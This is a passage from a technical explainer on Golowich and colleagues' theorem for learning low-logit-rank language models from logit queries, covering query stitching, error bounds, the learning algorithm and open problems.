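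$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathcal{L}\big(b\mid x_{1:s-1}\,a\,y_{s+1:t-1}\big)-R_s\big(x_{1:s-1}a,\;(y_{s+1:t-1},b)\big)\Big|\le\kappa.$$

The history and the future must be sampled independently because the matrix pairs every history with every future. If both came from the same sample, the average would cover only pairings of a history with its own future, and the matrix could be wrong on all the others. The learner needs the other pairings because it predicts how one history continues by querying different histories followed by the same tokens. The experiments also joined histories and futures from separate texts.

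Such stitched sequences can be very strange. From "the ship left the harbour at dawn" and "my aunt bakes bread every single Sunday", we can get "the ship left green every single". A small total variation distance barely constrains how a model continues such a sequence.

The copying model shows that the average error κ can be large even when the gap is almost zero. Suppose the true model follows it until the sixth copying error and then gives erratic logits that no low-rank matrix fits. A sequence from the copying model contains six errors with probability below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the gap is smaller than that. Stitching two samples together where the copying starts makes the second half repeat the bits of a different sample, so each repeated bit is wrong half the time. After 15 repeated bits, 85% of stitched sequences contain at least six errors and so reach the erratic logits.

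Golowich and colleagues assume that the models are close on the sequences their learner queries, rather than close in total variation. That is a stronger assumption in cases like this one, so their work does not show that a small gap is harmless.

There is some evidence that language models satisfy a weak version of it. In their earlier paper, Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the futures, which turned them into nonsense, and compared the matrix's main directions before and after. A large fraction of the directions nearly coincided. If one history's logits were close to a combination of other histories' logits on real text, they usually stayed close to the same combination on nonsense.

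They also used these combinations to generate text. For each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia, they approximated the prompt's logits as a combination of the logits after nonsense histories, then generated 15 tokens by querying only the nonsense histories, although finding the coefficients still required queries about the prompt itself. The resulting next-token distributions were closer to the model's than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. This suggests that the linear structure does not break down completely on strange sequences, but the approximation was rough, and the theorem requires an extremely accurate one.

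### The learning algorithm

For each position, the learner keeps a set of spanning histories, as in Liu and Moitra's algorithm, and a list of test futures. Each test future ends in a token whose logit the learner looks up. The list starts with a single future from a random sample.

To choose the spanning histories, the learner draws many samples from the model and cuts them off at the position in question. It selects a few histories whose logits on the test futures can be combined, with coefficients between −2 and 2, to give the logits of nearly every other history. It then draws fresh samples and uses the spanning histories to predict the logits along each one. If a prediction fails a check, the learner adds the future that exposed the failure to the test futures and starts again. It stops when every check succeeds.

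Testing on random futures would not be enough, because a difference that samples would almost never reveal can become important when logits are combined. Suppose that after one history the second of two tokens has a logit 40 below the first, and after another history it is only 20 below. The second token's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so a million samples will almost certainly show only the first token in both. But a combination that divides the logits by 40 leaves differences of 1 and ½, which give the first token probabilities of 73% and 62%. The learner therefore checks every possible token at the end of a future, and adds futures in response to the combinations that come up.

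#### How often a check can fail

Suppose first that the logit rank is exactly *r* and the answers are exact. Every history and every future then has a vector of *r* numbers, and each matrix entry is the inner product of a history's vector and a future's vector. The check compares two combinations of histories that should agree, so their difference on a future with vector ψ is *v*·ψ for a fixed vector *v*. The learner has already made the two combinations agree on the listed futures, so *v*·ψ is zero for all of them. If *v*·ψ is not zero for a new future, that future's vector cannot be a linear combination of the listed ones. Adding it raises the dimension of their span by one, which can happen at most *r* times at each position. With rank 10 and sequences of 20 tokens, the learner adds at most 200 futures.

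When the answers are only approximately low-rank, *v*·ψ is small on the listed futures instead of zero, and counting dimensions no longer works. Golowich and colleagues use the *elliptic potential lemma* instead. Let *M* be a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψ<sup>⊤</sup> over the listed futures. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$(v\cdot\psi)^2\le\big(v^\top M v\big)\big(\psi^\top M^{-1}\psi\big).$$

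The first factor on the right is small because the two combinations nearly agree on the listed futures. A large discrepancy on the new future therefore means that the second factor is large, and it is at least 1 if the threshold for failing the check is high enough. Adding ψ to the list multiplies the determinant of *M* by 1 + ψ<sup>⊤</sup>*M*<sup>−1</sup>ψ, so every failure at least doubles it. Since the vectors have bounded length, the determinant has a maximum, and the number of doublings before it gets there is at most about *r* multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The threshold has to exceed the error on the listed futures by a factor of about √*r*, up to logarithmic factors.

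#### Finding the coefficients

To predict the next token, the learner needs coefficients that express the current history in terms of the spanning histories. Updating these coefficients token by token, as in the change of basis, could multiply their size by the number of spanning histories at each step. With ten spanning histories and 20 tokens, the bound on their size is about 10²⁰. Liu and Moitra's projection in relative entropy is no longer a convex problem here, because combinations of logits become probabilities only after exponentiation.

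Golowich and colleagues' learner instead recomputes the coefficients for all positions whenever it needs a new token. Let *h*<sub>s,i</sub> be the spanning histories for position *s*, and let *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t</sub> be the tokens so far. The learner solves

$$\sum_i c_{s,i}\,\mathcal{L}(h_{s,i}\,y_s\,f)=\sum_j c_{s+1,j}\,\mathcal{L}(h_{s+1,j}\,f),\qquad |c_{s,i}|\le 2,$$

for all positions *s* < *t* and all test futures *f* for position *s* + 1, where ℒ now means the logit of the last token in the string. The left side appends the actual token *y*<sub>s</sub> to the old spanning histories, and the right side expresses the result in terms of the new ones. All the equations and limits are linear in the coefficients, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly.

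A solution exists for most sequences from the model, because every prefix of such a sequence probably has coefficients between −2 and 2 that make both sides equal the true logit. This requires the spanning histories to represent futures that start with any possible token and continue with a test future for the next position. The program may have other solutions, but the checks ensure that whichever one the solver finds usually predicts well. The remaining errors add up along the sequence instead of multiplying.

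After learning, the algorithm needs no further queries. It generates each token by solving a linear program that uses stored logits. The distribution it produces is close to the original model's but does not necessarily have low logit rank.

### Queries from two samples

In the new algorithm, unlike Liu and Moitra's, every spanning history is the beginning of a random sample, and every test future is a piece of a random sample with a chosen token at the end and sometimes another at the beginning. Every query therefore has the form

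$$x_{1:s-1}\;a\;y_{s+1:t-1},$$

where *x* and *y* are two of the *N* samples that the learner draws and *a* is any token. This is the central lemma of the proof. The learner can choose the pieces on the basis of earlier answers, but it never joins more than two, and it chooses at most one token in between.

The pool argument for active learning applies here to pairs of samples. It works if the model is close to low rank on every sequence the learner could build from a pair.

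Fix two samples and two positions. The error averaged over all *k*² choices of the tokens *a* and *b* is at most κ on average, where *k* is the number of possible tokens, so the largest error among these choices is at most *k*²κ on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds its average bound by a factor of 4*T*²*N*²/δ with probability at most δ/(4*T*²*N*²), where *T* is the sequence length. There are at most *T*²*N*² combinations of samples and positions. Except with probability δ/4, every answer the learner could receive is therefore within

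$$\frac{4}{\delta}\,T^2N^2k^2\kappa$$

of the low-rank matrices. The rest of the proof needs only this. It shows that the learner succeeds if every answer it receives is accurate enough, whatever the model does on sequences that the learner never queries.

### How small the average error must be

Let η be the target error in total variation distance. Up to constants and logarithms, and for a fixed probability of failure, the learner tolerates an error of η/(*T*³*r*^1.5) in every answer. The proof allows for *N* of order *T*¹³*r*⁴*k*/η⁴. Putting these into the bound gives the condition in the main theorem,

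$$\kappa\lesssim\frac{\eta^9}{T^{31}\,r^{9.5}\,k^4}.$$

If it holds, the learner's output is within η of the model with high probability. The learner makes about *T*¹³*r*⁴*k*⁴/η⁴ queries and runs in time polynomial in that number.

For sequences of 20 tokens, rank 10, two possible tokens and a target error of 0.1, the average error may be at most about 9 × 10⁻⁶¹. If every answer were guaranteed to be close to low rank, an error of 4 × 10⁻⁷ would be small enough. These limits differ by a factor of more than 10⁵³, which comes from the union bound over pairs of samples.

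The query bound is about 10²⁶, far more than this example requires. Binary sequences of length 20 have only 1,048,575 prefixes with a next token to predict, so a learner could query them all and copy the model exactly, without assuming anything about its structure. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is smaller than the number of prefixes only when sequences are longer than about 120 tokens. The theorem therefore matters because it shows that polynomial growth is possible, but the bound is not a realistic estimate of how the algorithm would perform in practice.

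The comparison with OLMo2-1b is also discouraging. The permitted error shrinks as the rank to the power −9.5, while the observed error shrinks as the rank to the power −0.1, a mismatch that Golowich and colleagues acknowledge. Going from rank 10 to rank 1,000 reduces the observed error by 37% and the permitted error by a factor of 10¹⁹, so choosing a higher rank to get a better fit takes the model further from meeting the theorem's condition. The algorithm might still work on OLMo2-1b, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

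Part of the mismatch seems easy to remove. The proof sets *N* to its bound on the number of queries, although only pairs of samples matter, and the central lemma needs fewer samples than queries. Using the lemma's sample count instead would lower the exponent of the rank from 9.5 to 7.5. But most of the loss would remain, because the argument treats all pairs of samples as potentially harmful.

### A weaker version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's theorem

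For Boolean functions with uniform inputs, the theorem yields a weaker form of Kushilevitz and Mansour's result. Suppose the truth *f* takes values between −1 and 1 and is close, in mean squared error, to a function *g* with at most *r* non-zero Fourier coefficients. We can turn *g* into a small language model that produces *n* random bits *x* and then a final bit that is 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{g(x)}}{1+e^{g(x)}}.$$

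The model's state consists of the *r* parities that appear in *g*. When the model produces a 1, each parity that includes that position changes sign. At the end, the model adds up the parities, weighted by their Fourier coefficients, to get *g*(*x*). The logit rank is therefore at most *r*. Queries to *f* are enough to simulate a logit oracle for the model built from *f* in the same way.

Stitching does no harm here. Joining the beginning of one uniformly random string to the end of another, with a random bit between them, gives another uniformly random string. If the learner chooses the middle bit, any particular string becomes at most twice as likely. So if the average error is small on ordinary inputs, it is also small on the queries.

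Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm reaches an error within a constant factor of the sparse function's own error. The new theorem allows a much smaller deviation from sparsity, because its target error must exceed a polynomial in the deviation, the number of bits and the number of coefficients. For a parity with η = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, even one changed label violates this condition unless the strings have close to 300 bits, whereas the self-correcting parity learner tolerates wrong labels on almost a quarter of all strings. Golowich and colleagues' learner covers a much broader class, but specialized methods are far more robust where they exist.

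### Open problems

Golowich and colleagues say it is easy to show that the permitted error must shrink polynomially as the sequence length and the number of tokens grow. They don't know whether it must also shrink as the rank grows. Their first open problem is to find a learner whose accuracy condition does not involve the rank.

Such a learner would remove the conflict between the exponents −9.5 and −0.1, since a higher rank would only improve the fit. It might still be impractical for a model like OLMo2-1b. If the observed rate continued, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 would require multiplying the rank by 10³⁰, and the number of queries would presumably grow with the rank.

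The other open problem is whether conditional samples can replace logits. They can if no logit is very large. When all logits are between −λ and λ, every token has probability at least *e*<sup>−2λ</sup>/*k*, so the learner can estimate each logit from a number of samples proportional to *e*<sup>2λ</sup>. For λ = 10, this factor is about 500 million. Some interfaces let users raise the *temperature*, which divides all logits by a chosen number before sampling. This makes rare tokens easier to observe. For example, a token with odds of one to a million has odds of about one to 2.7 at a temperature of 13.8. The learner can estimate the reduced logits and multiply them back, using a polynomial number of samples.

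Without temperature control, the problem may be much harder. Golowich and colleagues encode the sign of a weighted sum of a few parities in a model of low logit rank, with logits so large that the final bit almost always matches the sign. A conditional sample then reveals only the sign, whereas a logit query would reveal the value of the sum. An efficient learner that could reach exponentially small error using conditional samples would therefore learn all such functions from membership queries, which appears to be an open problem.

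Parallel work may already relax the accuracy condition. Mehrotra and colleagues told their reading group in April 2026 that it does, but gave no details. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also uses the low-rank structure, but to study how a model trained on a biased model's outputs picks up the bias, which does not require learning the whole distribution. It assumes that a response's log-probability is approximately the inner product of one vector for the system prompt and another for the user's prompt and the response.

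*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) again assumes that the truth lies exactly in the class. It studies a single attention layer, a basic component of most language models, in which one matrix determines how strongly the inputs influence each other. If the inputs have *d* coordinates and the matrix has rank *r*, on the order of *rd* queries recover the layer exactly. Each of the main queries consists of two random Gaussian vectors and gives one linear equation in the matrix's entries. Real inputs may look nothing like these vectors, so a layer that is slightly wrong on ordinary data could still produce arbitrary outputs on these queries.
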